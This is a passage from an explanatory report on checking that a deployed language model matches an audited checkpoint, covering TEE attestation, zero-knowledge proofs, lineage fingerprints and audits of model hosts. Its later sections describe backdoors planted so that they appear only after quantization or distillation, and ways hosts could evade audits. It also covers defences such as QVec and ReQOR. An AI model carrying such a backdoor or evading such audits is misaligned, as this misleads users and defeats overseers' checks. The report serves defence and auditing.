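Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel, applies secure hardware to machine learning. Before each step, a program called the attestation client hashes the inputs and has a verification service check their records. The step then runs inside a TEE. Afterward, the client hashes the outputs and signs a record with a key that the TEE generated.

Each record includes the hash of the record for every input that passed the check. In the ministry's example, the merge record would contain the hashes of two earlier records, one for the audited checkpoint and one for the coding model. The quantization record would link back to both through the records of the steps in between. If the contractor later rewrote the coding model's record, its hash would no longer match the one in the merge record.

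In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. The tests involved fine-tuning BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and a model that ranks search results. Spoczynski and colleagues describe attestation for graphics processors as an unsolved integration problem, so the figure may not hold for a large model trained on many such processors.

### Quantization while a model loads

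A TEE could also be used when a server rounds the weights as it loads them. The host would start the serving software in a TEE, and the software would check the signed checkpoint's hash, round the weights, and report the hash and the settings it used. The rounded weights would never leave the TEE, so the ministry wouldn't need a hash of them as long as it trusted the loading program. If the ministry's connection ended inside the TEE, it would also know that its prompts reached that program.

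The report would describe the server only at the moment the report was made. vLLM lets an operator add an adapter later, so the approved program would have to refuse adapters or issue a new record for each one. The whole model would also have to fit in protected memory, including on any GPUs the server uses. A quantizer doesn't need to hold the whole model in memory because it can process a file one tensor at a time.

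### Checking a fine-tuning run in pieces

Training needs even more memory than serving, and running it entirely in a TEE can be very slow. Jin and colleagues tried this with an image model small enough to fit in one, and the job took 211 seconds instead of the usual 7. Their alternative, AFTUNE, lets a provider train on ordinary graphics processors and uses the TEE only to check parts of the run afterwards.

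AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. For each block, the provider saves the numbers passing between layers at the block's edges, and the weights and optimizer state (the running statistics that guide each update) at its start and end. The provider sends hashes of all this to the client. After training, the client picks some blocks to check. For each one, a TEE loads the saved numbers, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results with what the provider saved. One block's end is the next block's start, so the whole run is correct if every block is correct.

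Using blocks of four layers and eight steps increased the training time of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, by 17 per cent, from 115 to 135 seconds for 2,048 training samples. The provider had to store 206 gigabytes for those samples, and at that rate a million samples would need about 100 terabytes. Preparing and checking one block took up to about 106 seconds, so a client is likely to check only a few blocks.

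Checking a sample of blocks, like sampling parts of a quantized file, works best against widespread tampering. If the client checks ten of 1,000 blocks at random, it has about a 65 per cent chance of catching a provider that altered 100 of them, but only a 1 per cent chance if the provider altered one. Jin and colleagues reply that the provider must commit to its hashes before it knows which blocks the client will check, and that a single detection would destroy its reputation. The client can also concentrate on likely targets, such as the blocks that read the training data. This gives a commercial provider good reason to behave, but it may not deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

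The TEE's arithmetic also differs slightly from a graphics processor's, so AFTUNE accepts results within a tolerance. Jin and colleagues found that, for fine-tuned weights, the differences that arise without tampering were small enough for this check to work. When they used the same method to check a model's answers in bfloat16, the differences were large enough for an attacker to hide changes among them. Calculating in 32 bits reduced the differences by a factor of at least 1,000.

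AFTUNE assumes that the client supplies the training data. In the ministry's example, the contractor chose the data for the coding model, so a successful check would show only that the contractor trained the model on the data it declared.

### What a zero-knowledge proof would show

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then proves that the committed weights satisfy certain equations.

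Quantization and merging are well suited to cryptographic proof because their equations are simple. In hundredths, the weight 0.31 is 31 and a quantization step of 0.1 is 10. A code *q* is correct if 31 − 10*q* lies between −5 and 5. Code 3 gives 1 and passes, while code 4 gives −9 and fails. For an equal merge of 0.31 and 0.41 into 0.36, the prover would show that 2 × 36 = 31 + 41. It would do this for every weight without revealing any of them.

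A proof for a real GGUF file would be harder because it would have to cover the search for each scale as well as the rounding. If it covered only the rounding, a dishonest quantizer could choose damaging scales and round correctly to them. No published proof of quantization appears to exist, and none of the systems described here proves a merge. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) concerns proofs that a quantized model produced a certain answer, not that someone quantized the model correctly. The nearest precedent may be *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), which concerns proofs that a particular compiler turned a given source program into a given binary.

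### Proving that someone trained an adapter

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, proves each step of training an adapter. The trainer commits to the base weights, the adapter's two thin matrices and the intermediate results. The proof then shows, without revealing the weights or the data, that the trainer correctly ran the model on the data, worked out the corrections and updated the adapter.

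To check large matrix calculations with little computation, the system represents the matrices as polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so if a result is wrong, comparing both sides of the equation at one point chosen at random from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values will almost certainly reveal the error. For functions that are hard to express as polynomials, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values.

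Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one graphics processor. For a single training step on one sample, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds. For the slowest model, proving a short run of 1,000 such steps would take more than nine days, while checking the proofs would take about an hour.

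In the more recent *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid proving the full training, which they consider too computationally demanding for language models. The developer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses some texts, so the developer can't tailor the weights to them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and verification took less than half a second. This could give the ministry a reliable test score for a secret model, but it wouldn't show which checkpoint the model came from.

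Both systems also calculate with whole numbers instead of the floating-point numbers in the signed file. Liang and colleagues say their proofs are for an integer-quantized copy of the weights. The proof therefore covers another derived model, which someone still has to connect to the signed checkpoint. The simplest solution would be for the developer to make the integer copy and sign the commitment together with the checkpoint's hash.

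### What can go wrong with each method

Anyone relying on a TEE has to trust the processor's manufacturer and firmware. Hugenroth and colleagues report that recent attacks on popular TEEs, including AMD's, have broken their integrity protection, so an attacker could interfere with the protected program. Manufacturers usually fix such flaws promptly with firmware updates. Since the attestation report includes the firmware version, buyers can reject files made on vulnerable machines and ask the contractor to make them again. Remaking the files restores the chain of custody, but it can't make the developer's weights secret again if an attack exposed them.

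Physical access is harder to deal with. Hugenroth and colleagues say memory encryption resists even probes placed between the processor and its memory. Arko and Asad, writing six months later, warn that such devices can break a TEE's guarantees, and exclude them from what Kettle protects against. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, and Jin and colleagues exclude all attacks on TEEs. Yet a contractor that runs its own servers has physical access to them. The ministry would be safer if the TEE were in its own building or with a company that has no stake in the result.

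Where the output is repeatable, the ministry can also rely less on any one manufacturer. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same build on TEEs from several manufacturers and comparing the results. If all the outputs match, only one of the manufacturers has to be trustworthy, and the buyer doesn't need to know which. The comparison depends on repeatable output, which is another reason to turn off fused arithmetic for GGUF files.

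A zero-knowledge proof relies on cryptographic assumptions instead of trusted hardware, but its designers still have to define exactly what it proves. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a review of such schemes, found that the designers of zkCNN, a system for image models, gave no security definition for their proof of accuracy, so it is unclear what the proof guarantees. Similarly, a TEE's measurement identifies the approved program but doesn't show that the program is correct. If the program has a bug that damages some layers, the processor will still sign the report. Recomputing with the same faulty program wouldn't reveal the bug either.

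As with recomputation, a successful check doesn't show that the inputs are harmless. Arko and Asad say that attestation proves where software came from, not what its authors intended. Proofs of training have the same limit. According to *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), they show that someone trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. The paper's threat model excludes a provider that freely chooses or forges the dataset.

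### Choosing a method for each step

| | Recomputation | Whole step in a TEE | Sampled blocks (AFTUNE) | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Each checker repeats the step | 14% for software builds, under 8% for small fine-tuning runs | 11–36% for the language models tested, plus storage and checks | About 5–13 minutes per one-sample training step |
| Who needs the weights | Every checker | The program in the TEE | The provider and the program in the TEE | The prover |
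| Must the output be repeatable? | Yes | No | Within a tolerance | No |
| What the buyer trusts | The tool and at least one honest checker | The manufacturer, the program and whoever has physical access | The same, and that the sample includes any altered block | The cryptography and the definition of the claim |
| Tested on | GGUF quantization | Software builds and small fine-tuning runs | Fine-tuning, up to 14 billion weights | Adapter training, up to 13 billion weights |

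For open weights and a repeatable quantizer, recomputation is the better choice because the ministry doesn't have to trust a hardware manufacturer or the physical security of the contractor's building. A TEE would help most with merging the adapter and computing the importance matrix, two short steps that an outsider may not be able to repeat exactly. Sampled checks could cover the contractor's fine-tuning and the adapter's training if both trainers agreed to store the data. The training run that produced the original checkpoint is too large for any of these methods at present, so the ministry still has to trust the developer's account of it.

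## Can tests of weights or outputs show which model is running?

A ministry that gets no usable records from its supplier can still test the model. If it has the weights, it can check whether they descend from the checkpoint its auditors examined, and if it can only send prompts to a host, whether the answers fit the version the host claims to run. Both tests measure similarity, so they are good at exposing a supplier that has swapped in a different model, but they can miss a small, deliberate change that barely alters the similarity.

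### How a lineage test compares weights

Training usually starts from random weights, and two models with different random starts end up with almost entirely different weights, even if their designs are identical. Quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights only slightly, so most of the original pattern survives. A lineage test measures how much of that pattern two models share.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how closely two lists of weights match. It treats each list as an arrow, and is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. For example, rounding turned the weights 0.31, -0.12, 0.08 and 0.50 into 0.3, -0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which have a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals. The adapted weights, 0.33, -0.13, 0.12 and 0.48, score 0.997. Matches this close could be luck with only four weights, but not with millions.

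Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, an open-source tool, combines this kind of comparison with four others. Two compare the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. A third compares the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes, and the fourth compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. A user can compare two models directly. The tool can also scan one model against a database of about 150 base models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

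Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, with a threshold of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized derivative, including models that another organisation had fine-tuned and released under a new name. It misclassified four pairs, all involving drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model to four narrower layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. All four appear to be related pairs that the tool missed; if so, it made no false matches. But 56 unrelated pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare. A tool that wrongly matched 5 per cent of unrelated pairs would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of making no false matches among 56.

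Before loading any weights, the tool compares the two models' configuration files, which describe their architecture. If these match closely enough, it reports a "Confirmed Match" and takes its final score from the configuration alone, according to the package documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*. But Cisco points out that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. A supplier could replace every weight, keep the configuration and still get a confirmed match. The ministry should therefore read the separate scores for the weights, which the tool also reports.

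### Checking that weights and behaviour changed together

A thief can deny that a model descends from someone else's, and a publisher can falsely claim that its model descends from a respected one. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for both cases, which checks whether the difference in behaviour between two models fits the difference in their weights.

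The test starts by building a third model from the supposed parent P, the supposed child C and the initial weights from which the parent's training began:

W_D = W₀ + W_P − W_C

If a weight started at 0.05, reached 0.31 in the parent and is 0.33 in the child, its value in the third model is 0.03. The third model represents what fine-tuning changed. The tester runs all three models on a set of probe inputs and converts their responses into vectors. If the child came from the parent, its vector and the third model's vector should add up to roughly the parent's.

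Shang and colleagues presented the method at USENIX Security and report that it reliably verified lineage for image classifiers, image generators and large language models. Their scenarios include a thief who prunes a stolen model or fine-tunes it repeatedly to hide its origin. The test needs the parent's initial weights, which often only the developer has. It also subtracts one model's weights from another's, so it doesn't suit a distilled student whose weights have different dimensions.

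Their theorem shows only that this consistency is necessary for descent, so failing the test is evidence against a claimed parent, but passing it doesn't prove the claim.

### Why unrelated models can look alike

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a position-by-position comparison of the weights. Some fingerprinting methods avoid this problem by comparing representations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text.

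Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that such comparisons can link unrelated models. Part of the problem was statistical. With 200 samples of 8,192 random numbers each, the usual similarity measure gave two unrelated sets a score of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001.

Even with the correction, pairs drawn from seven language models that did not descend from one another scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Under REEF, an earlier fingerprint, a score below 0.5 indicates that two models are unrelated, so none of these pairs would have counted as unrelated. In a test of REEF's procedure, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its instruction-tuned version (0.674). Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text for the same task learn to represent that text in similar ways.

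Their own fingerprint, TrFP, records how the representation changes from layer to layer. Suppose a representation has only two numbers and goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) to (1, 3). The first layer moves it by 1 and the second by 2, and it ends up 3 away from where it started. Swapping the two numbers at every step leaves all these distances the same, so reordering the model's units doesn't affect the fingerprint.

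Tang and colleagues report that TrFP fingerprints distinguished related models from unrelated ones and remained reliable after quantization, fine-tuning, pruning and merging. Each fingerprint is under 0.3 megabytes, so a developer could easily publish one with each checkpoint. But calculating one requires access to the model's internal numbers, which API users don't have.

A match is little evidence of which version is running. All three methods identify a fine-tuned model as a relative of its parent, regardless of what it learned in fine-tuning. A merged model is likely to resemble each of its parents, so a match with the audited checkpoint wouldn't rule out a second, unaudited parent. If a distilled student started from the weights of a model other than its teacher, a test would be more likely to identify that model than the teacher.

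### Comparing a host's tokens with a trusted copy

API users can compare a host's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, but the same prompt can produce different answers even when the host is running the same model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores before choosing the token with the highest.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this variation by having the host and the tester use the same random seed, the number from which software generates the noise. The tester runs the trusted copy over the host's answer and calculates a penalty for each token, which is how far the host's choice scores below the copy's own choice after the noise is added. Suppose the copy scores one token 2.0 and another 1.5, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the copy chooses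 the first token. The penalty is zero if the host also returned the first token and 0.2 if it returned the second.

This method, Token-DiFR, then averages the penalties over many tokens. Honest hosts and testers chose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time, and the few disagreements came from small differences in floating-point arithmetic. Quantization causes more and larger disagreements. A 300-token batch from a model quantized to four bits scored higher than an honest one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens when they left the weights alone and quantized only the cache (intermediate results that the model reuses as it writes) to eight bits.

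The tester must decide how much honest variation to allow. For one model with 30 billion weights, running the same weights in different serving software changed the answers about as much as the eight-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded those runs from their main honest baseline, but said users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness in sampling, so they didn't need to share a seed. Each service answered the same 2,000 prompts, producing about 500,000 tokens. They compared the results with their own copies of the model, run at several levels of precision. Groq's score was close to the 16-bit copy's, and Silicon Flow's was close to the eight-bit copy's, consistent with the settings both companies advertised.

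Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Inspection showed that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. The score alone couldn't be used to distinguish this template difference from a change in the weights.

A dishonest host could also pass such an audit by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary requests, the tester needs a host that accepts seeds and discloses how it generates the noise. vLLM already lets users set a seed for each request. The tester also needs the weights, so the method works only for open models or for a developer checking a host that serves its closed model.

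If the host cooperates, tests can be much shorter. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the host sends a compressed sample of the model's internal numbers with each answer, and two tokens are enough to detect four-bit quantization. But this shows only that the right model processed the text. A host could write the text some other way, then run it through the right model to get numbers that pass the test.

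*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, by how closely their output probabilities matched a 16-bit reference. The 13 services running at 16 bits averaged 99.7 out of 100, and the six eight-bit or "turbo" services averaged 92.1. The lower-precision services also scored 9 percentage points lower on a hard mathematics test, so the difference can matter to users. The providers had labelled these services themselves, so the result shows that the method can recognise quantization, but not that any provider had hidden it.

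### Auditing a closed model with random requests

For closed models, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose an audit in which the provider keeps its weights secret:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model.
2. With each answer, it sends a hash of the scores from which the model chose its tokens.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and reveals itself only after receiving the answers.
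4. The provider proves how far its scores were from those of the full-precision model.

In the prototype, secure hardware (a TEE on an ordinary processor) produces the proof. This takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but the provider has to do it only for audited requests. Recording the scores slows normal service by at most about 1 per cent.

The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens have scores far from the reference. When Guo and colleagues ran four models in eight-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, they detected between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of the requests, depending on the model and the task. When a smaller model from the same family answered instead, they detected 42 to 99 per cent. They flagged no honest requests, but they tested only a few thousand, so they had to extrapolate their false-alarm rate of less than 1 in 100,000.

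An auditor who sends many requests can catch a provider even with a low detection rate. Suppose a provider uses eight-bit arithmetic for a tenth of its requests and the auditor can detect 1 per cent of those. Each audited request then has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the provider, and about 3,000 requests give a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection.

If the provider cheats on only 1 per cent of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000 requests. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, an honest provider would have about a 26 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, so a single flag doesn't prove cheating. Guo and colleagues, who assume 3,000 audits a day, tolerate up to three flags. They would catch the cheating provider on at least 30 per cent of days, and almost certainly within a month.

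They assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money and cheats on at least a tenth of its requests. They exclude providers that would use extra computation to serve a different model. These assumptions are reasonable for consumer protection, but someone trying to influence a ministry's intelligence summaries might be willing to pay more and interfere with far fewer answers.

### Testing with nothing but the returned text

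*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that requires neither the weights nor the provider's help. The tester asks the service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and different models are biased towards different ones. The tester first collects answers from the genuine model and some likely substitutes. An answer from the service then counts as a "tell" if it would be very unusual for the genuine model.

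Let ε be the share of requests that the host diverts to a substitute, and *q* the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. Each query then has at least an ε*q* chance of producing one. By the same calculation as for sampling parts of a quantized file, the number of queries *m* that keeps the chance of missing every tell no higher than a chosen limit δ is

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

With δ at 5 per cent, ln(1/δ) is about 3. The table shows how many queries are needed if half of the substitute's answers are tells. The last column shows how rare tells must be in the genuine model's answers to keep the risk of falsely accusing an honest host below 5 per cent.

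| Requests diverted | Queries needed | Highest tell rate for the genuine model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 1 in 400 |
| 5% | 120 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1% | 600 | 1 in 12,000 |

The formula works only if the substitute produces tells much more often than the genuine model, which a quantized copy may not do. Suppose 1 per cent of the genuine model's answers are tells and 2 per cent of the quantized copy's are. The tester must then compare rates rather than wait for a single tell. With a 5 per cent risk of each type of error, this takes about 1,600 queries if the host always uses the quantized copy, and about 112,000 if it does so for a tenth of requests. Zhang and colleagues show that, for models this similar, the number of queries grows roughly with the square of 1/ε.

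IRIS was tested on 272 pairings of 17 models, with a simulated host that diverted 30 per cent of requests. In 218 pairings the models differed enough for the test to work. With 80 queries, it caught the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. These rates are for one model standing in for another, not for a quantized copy. The other 54 pairings included closely related models, and a quantized copy is even closer to its original, so the test may not work on one.

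Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare live services that offered the same open model. They found differences between the providers in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and to differences in low-level software. So IRIS can detect quantization in practice, but it could also flag a host that had changed only its software.

### What a close match can hide

All of these tests have to tolerate differences caused by legitimate changes, so they can also miss tampering. Suppose someone changes 10,000 weights in a model with 7 billion, moving each by one standard deviation. The cosine similarity with the original is still about 0.9999993, higher than ordinary rounding gave in the four-weight example. A threshold strict enough to catch this edit would also reject legitimate quantized copies. The weight-difference statistic had the same problem with quantized files. A small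 adapter is just as easy to miss, since lineage tests are designed to accept fine-tuned models as relatives.

Tests of outputs have a similar gap, because they sample only some of the prompts a model might receive. A host could apply an adapter only when a request contains a certain phrase, which might appear in one request in a million. Even if every affected answer revealed the adapter, a tester would need about 3 million queries, according to the formula, for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. This assumes that the tester's prompts contain the phrase as often as real requests do. A test that asks only for random digits would never trigger the adapter.

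A determined supplier can also try to train a model to pass the test. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

The tests can still help a buyer who has no records. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, examined unofficial resellers of model access and found that about 46 per cent of their services failed a fingerprint check. One service sold as GPT-5 matched a model with 9 billion weights. Undeclared parent models are also a concern. Cisco uses Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built partly on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, to show why buyers need to know a model's origins.

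A ministry could scan any weights it receives for undeclared parent models, and regularly send its host ordinary-looking requests with fixed seeds. If a result looked wrong, the ministry could ask for the host's files, launch settings and conversation template to find out whether the cause was a different model or just an old system prompt.

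## Can hidden behaviour appear only after an honest transformation?

A model can misbehave even when it passes every check described so far, so that the developer's signature is valid, the auditors found nothing wrong with the checkpoint, an outsider has rebuilt the quantized file bit for bit, and tests suggest that the host runs that file. In laboratory experiments, quantized models have done things that their checkpoints did not, because somebody had prepared the checkpoints to cause this. Everyone who handled the models afterwards was honest. Distillation, merging and adapters can also produce a model that behaves differently from the parts somebody approved.

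### When rounding is the trigger

In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the trigger is quantization rather than something in the prompt. The model behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves once someone rounds its weights.

Rounding can change behaviour because many small errors can add up. Imagine a model that refuses a request if the sum of four weights is above 1.3. If each weight is 0.34, the sum is 1.36 and the model refuses. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns each weight into 0.3, so the sum falls to 1.2 and the model complies. Each weight moves by only 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 maximum for this rounding. Normally some weights round up and others down, so most of the errors cancel out, but a checkpoint can be prepared so that they add up. Error limits like those in Sharif's draft wouldn't reveal this.

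Seo, Park and Park credit *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) with the first demonstration in language models that quantization can trigger hidden behaviour, using simple rounding methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) reported that prepared checkpoints could also turn harmful under nine common GGUF formats. The main differences they reported between the original and quantized models were 88.7 per cent for writing insecure code, 85.0 per cent for inserting chosen content and 30.1 per cent for refusing harmless requests.

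In Egashira and colleagues' scenario, the attacker prepares the checkpoint before a different, honest party downloads and quantizes it. The attacker can't change the quantization algorithm. Sharif's draft appears instead to attribute the 88.7 per cent to weight injection during quantization, which would mean that the quantizer tampered with the file. The difference matters because re-derivation can expose a dishonest quantizer but not a prepared checkpoint.

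In a preliminary run, Liu and Tsai tried the code from *Mind the Gap* on a model with 0.5 billion weights and did not get a working attack. A single run on a small model is weak evidence against the paper's results on three models, but it suggests that the attack may not carry over easily to every model.

### Cancelling the effect before rounding

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a repair called QVec. It quantizes the model once and measures how far each weight moved:

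δ = Q(W) − W

It then shifts the original weights a fraction α of that distance in the opposite direction, and quantizes the result:

W' = W − αδ

Suppose α is 0.3 and the step is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 first rounds to 0.3, so δ is −0.04 and the shifted weight is 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.32 shifts only to 0.326 and still rounds to 0.3. QVec therefore changes the codes of weights that were close to a rounding boundary. These make up about 23 per cent of the weights if rounding errors are evenly spread and the step stays the same. In the four-weight example, all four would now round to 0.4, and the model would refuse again. However, the changed weights end up further from their original values than they would with ordinary rounding.

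Yang and colleagues tested the repair, QVec, on language models in one eight-bit and two four-bit formats. A Gemma model with 2 billion weights, prepared to insert a keyword, did so in 0.07 per cent of its answers at full precision and in 80 to 93 per cent after quantization. QVec brought the rate back to 0.07 per cent in all three formats. In a version prepared to refuse harmless requests, quantization raised refusals from about 2 per cent to between 26 and 61 per cent, and QVec reduced them to between 3 and 10 per cent. In a smaller coding model, quantization cut the share of secure code from between 49 and 80 per cent to under 5 per cent, and QVec raised it to at least 77 per cent.

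The repair can make a model less capable. In one of the four-bit formats, it lowered the keyword model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.9 to 31.9. Choosing α is also difficult for a ministry that doesn't know whether its model is compromised, because it has no examples of the attack to test against. Yang and colleagues tried several values, kept those that preserved accuracy and, where they had examples of the attack, chose the one that suppressed it best.

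### Correcting the quantized model's output

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction. It first runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts. At each layer, it gives the full-precision and quantized versions the same input, to keep errors from earlier layers out of the comparison, and records how their outputs differ. It then finds the directions in which the outputs differ most and restores the full-precision output along those directions only.

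Suppose a layer should output (1.0, 2.0) and the quantized version outputs (0.7, 1.9). If the largest differences are usually in the first number, ReQOR corrects only that number, giving (1.0, 1.9). The correction consists of two thin matrices per layer, like a LoRA adapter, but ReQOR calculates them directly instead of training them.

The experiments tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights against three published attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of each behaviour across the twelve combinations of model and attack, with each rate averaged over the quantization formats.

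| Behaviour | Full precision | After quantization | After full ReQOR repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting chosen content | 0–0.7% | 16–99% | 0–1.3% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0–3.3% | 11–100% | 0–11.3% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0–14.9% | 78–92% | 0–4.4% |

Some prepared checkpoints showed some harmful behaviour even before transformation. One complied with 14.9 per cent of harmful requests at full precision, so a careful auditor might have questioned it.

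The full repair increased the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. The same models take 9.74 gibibytes at 32 bits, so they would take about 4.87 at 16 bits, and a buyer with that much memory could run them unquantized. A smaller repair, limited to 32 directions per layer, took 2.90 gibibytes but left rates of up to 11.8 per cent.

Seo and colleagues also tried a fourth attack, which works differently from the other three. After quantization, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 68 per cent of tests. QVec lowered this only to 66 per cent, while ReQOR lowered it to 7 per cent with the small repair and 0.3 per cent with the full one. A defence that works against known attacks can therefore fail against a new kind. ReQOR may also fail this way, since nobody has tested it against an attacker who tries to keep the differences small on harmless prompts.

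The main tests of both defences used simpler formats than GGUF. Both defences also require the full-precision weights, which a buyer of a closed model may not have. They assume that the full-precision model behaves well, so they would leave an ordinary backdoor in the checkpoint untouched.

A repaired model is also a new derived model. After a QVec repair, the model's codes no longer match an honest quantization of the signed checkpoint, so an outsider would need α and the exact procedure to rebuild it. ReQOR's correction depends on statistics from sample prompts, like an importance matrix, so it might be as hard to regenerate exactly. The transforming party would have to keep the correction, include its hash in the record and have the repaired model audited again.

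### What a student learns from a backdoored teacher

Distillation can pass a teacher's backdoor to a student, but different inputs may trigger it in the student. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inherited or Learned?*, using teachers that gave a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained a certain two-letter string. They used three model families and three random seeds for each design. They distilled each teacher into a smaller student using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string, either at a random position or at the end.

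Every model was tested with the correct string, six other two-letter strings and no string. A model's selectivity is its refusal rate with the correct string minus its average refusal rate with the wrong ones. The Qwen teachers trained with randomly placed strings refused 96 per cent of the time with the correct string and 51 per cent with the wrong ones, a selectivity of 0.45. A selectivity near zero can mean that the backdoor is gone or that any odd string triggers it.

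The last column of the table covers students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. Their training data paired the 150 prompts containing the string with the refusal, and the rest with human-written answers.

| Family and position of the string | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
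| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the string was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. Auditing the teacher would not have protected a developer whose training data already contained those 150 examples. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher to learn the backdoor.

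A test that detects a backdoor in the teacher can miss it in the student. Gemma teachers trained with the string at the end of a prompt also refused 44 to 89 per cent of the time when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent of the time with the string in the middle, but 85 to 88 per cent with it at the end. An auditor who tested only the middle could wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend testing several positions, giving the teacher and student the same inputs, and training a comparison student without the teacher.

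When no training prompt contained the string, the students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero, which suggests that a developer could prevent this kind of transfer by removing such prompts. But *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found that a refusal backdoor can pass to students that never saw an example of it, if they are trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These students refused 20.5 per cent of prompts containing a trigger on average, and 85.5 per cent in the highest case. Students trained on the teacher's written output refused only 1.7 per cent, slightly less than the 2.2 per cent for models with no distillation. The probabilities contain information about alternative answers that does not appear in the written output.

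The two studies may disagree partly because they counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal. In Mansurov and colleagues' study, the students refused in their own words. A language model acting as judge classed 85.5 per cent of answers as refusals in one case, but none of the students' answers in any case contained the teacher's exact sentence. Sumit and colleagues could therefore have missed a student that inherited the refusal but paraphrased it. However, Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments with only one seed, so their exact rates may not be reliable.

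A distillation record should therefore state whether the student learned from the teacher's text or from its output probabilities. Backdoors seem to pass more easily through probabilities, which developers are also less likely to have saved.

Traits that depend less on specific conditions may also pass from teacher to student through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from the science test ARC-Challenge and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers scored 56.3 per cent on the test, compared with 47.4 per cent for a student whose teacher had not trained on the questions. A loyalty that influences many ordinary answers might spread in the same way, but neither study tested a loyalty of this kind.

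### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

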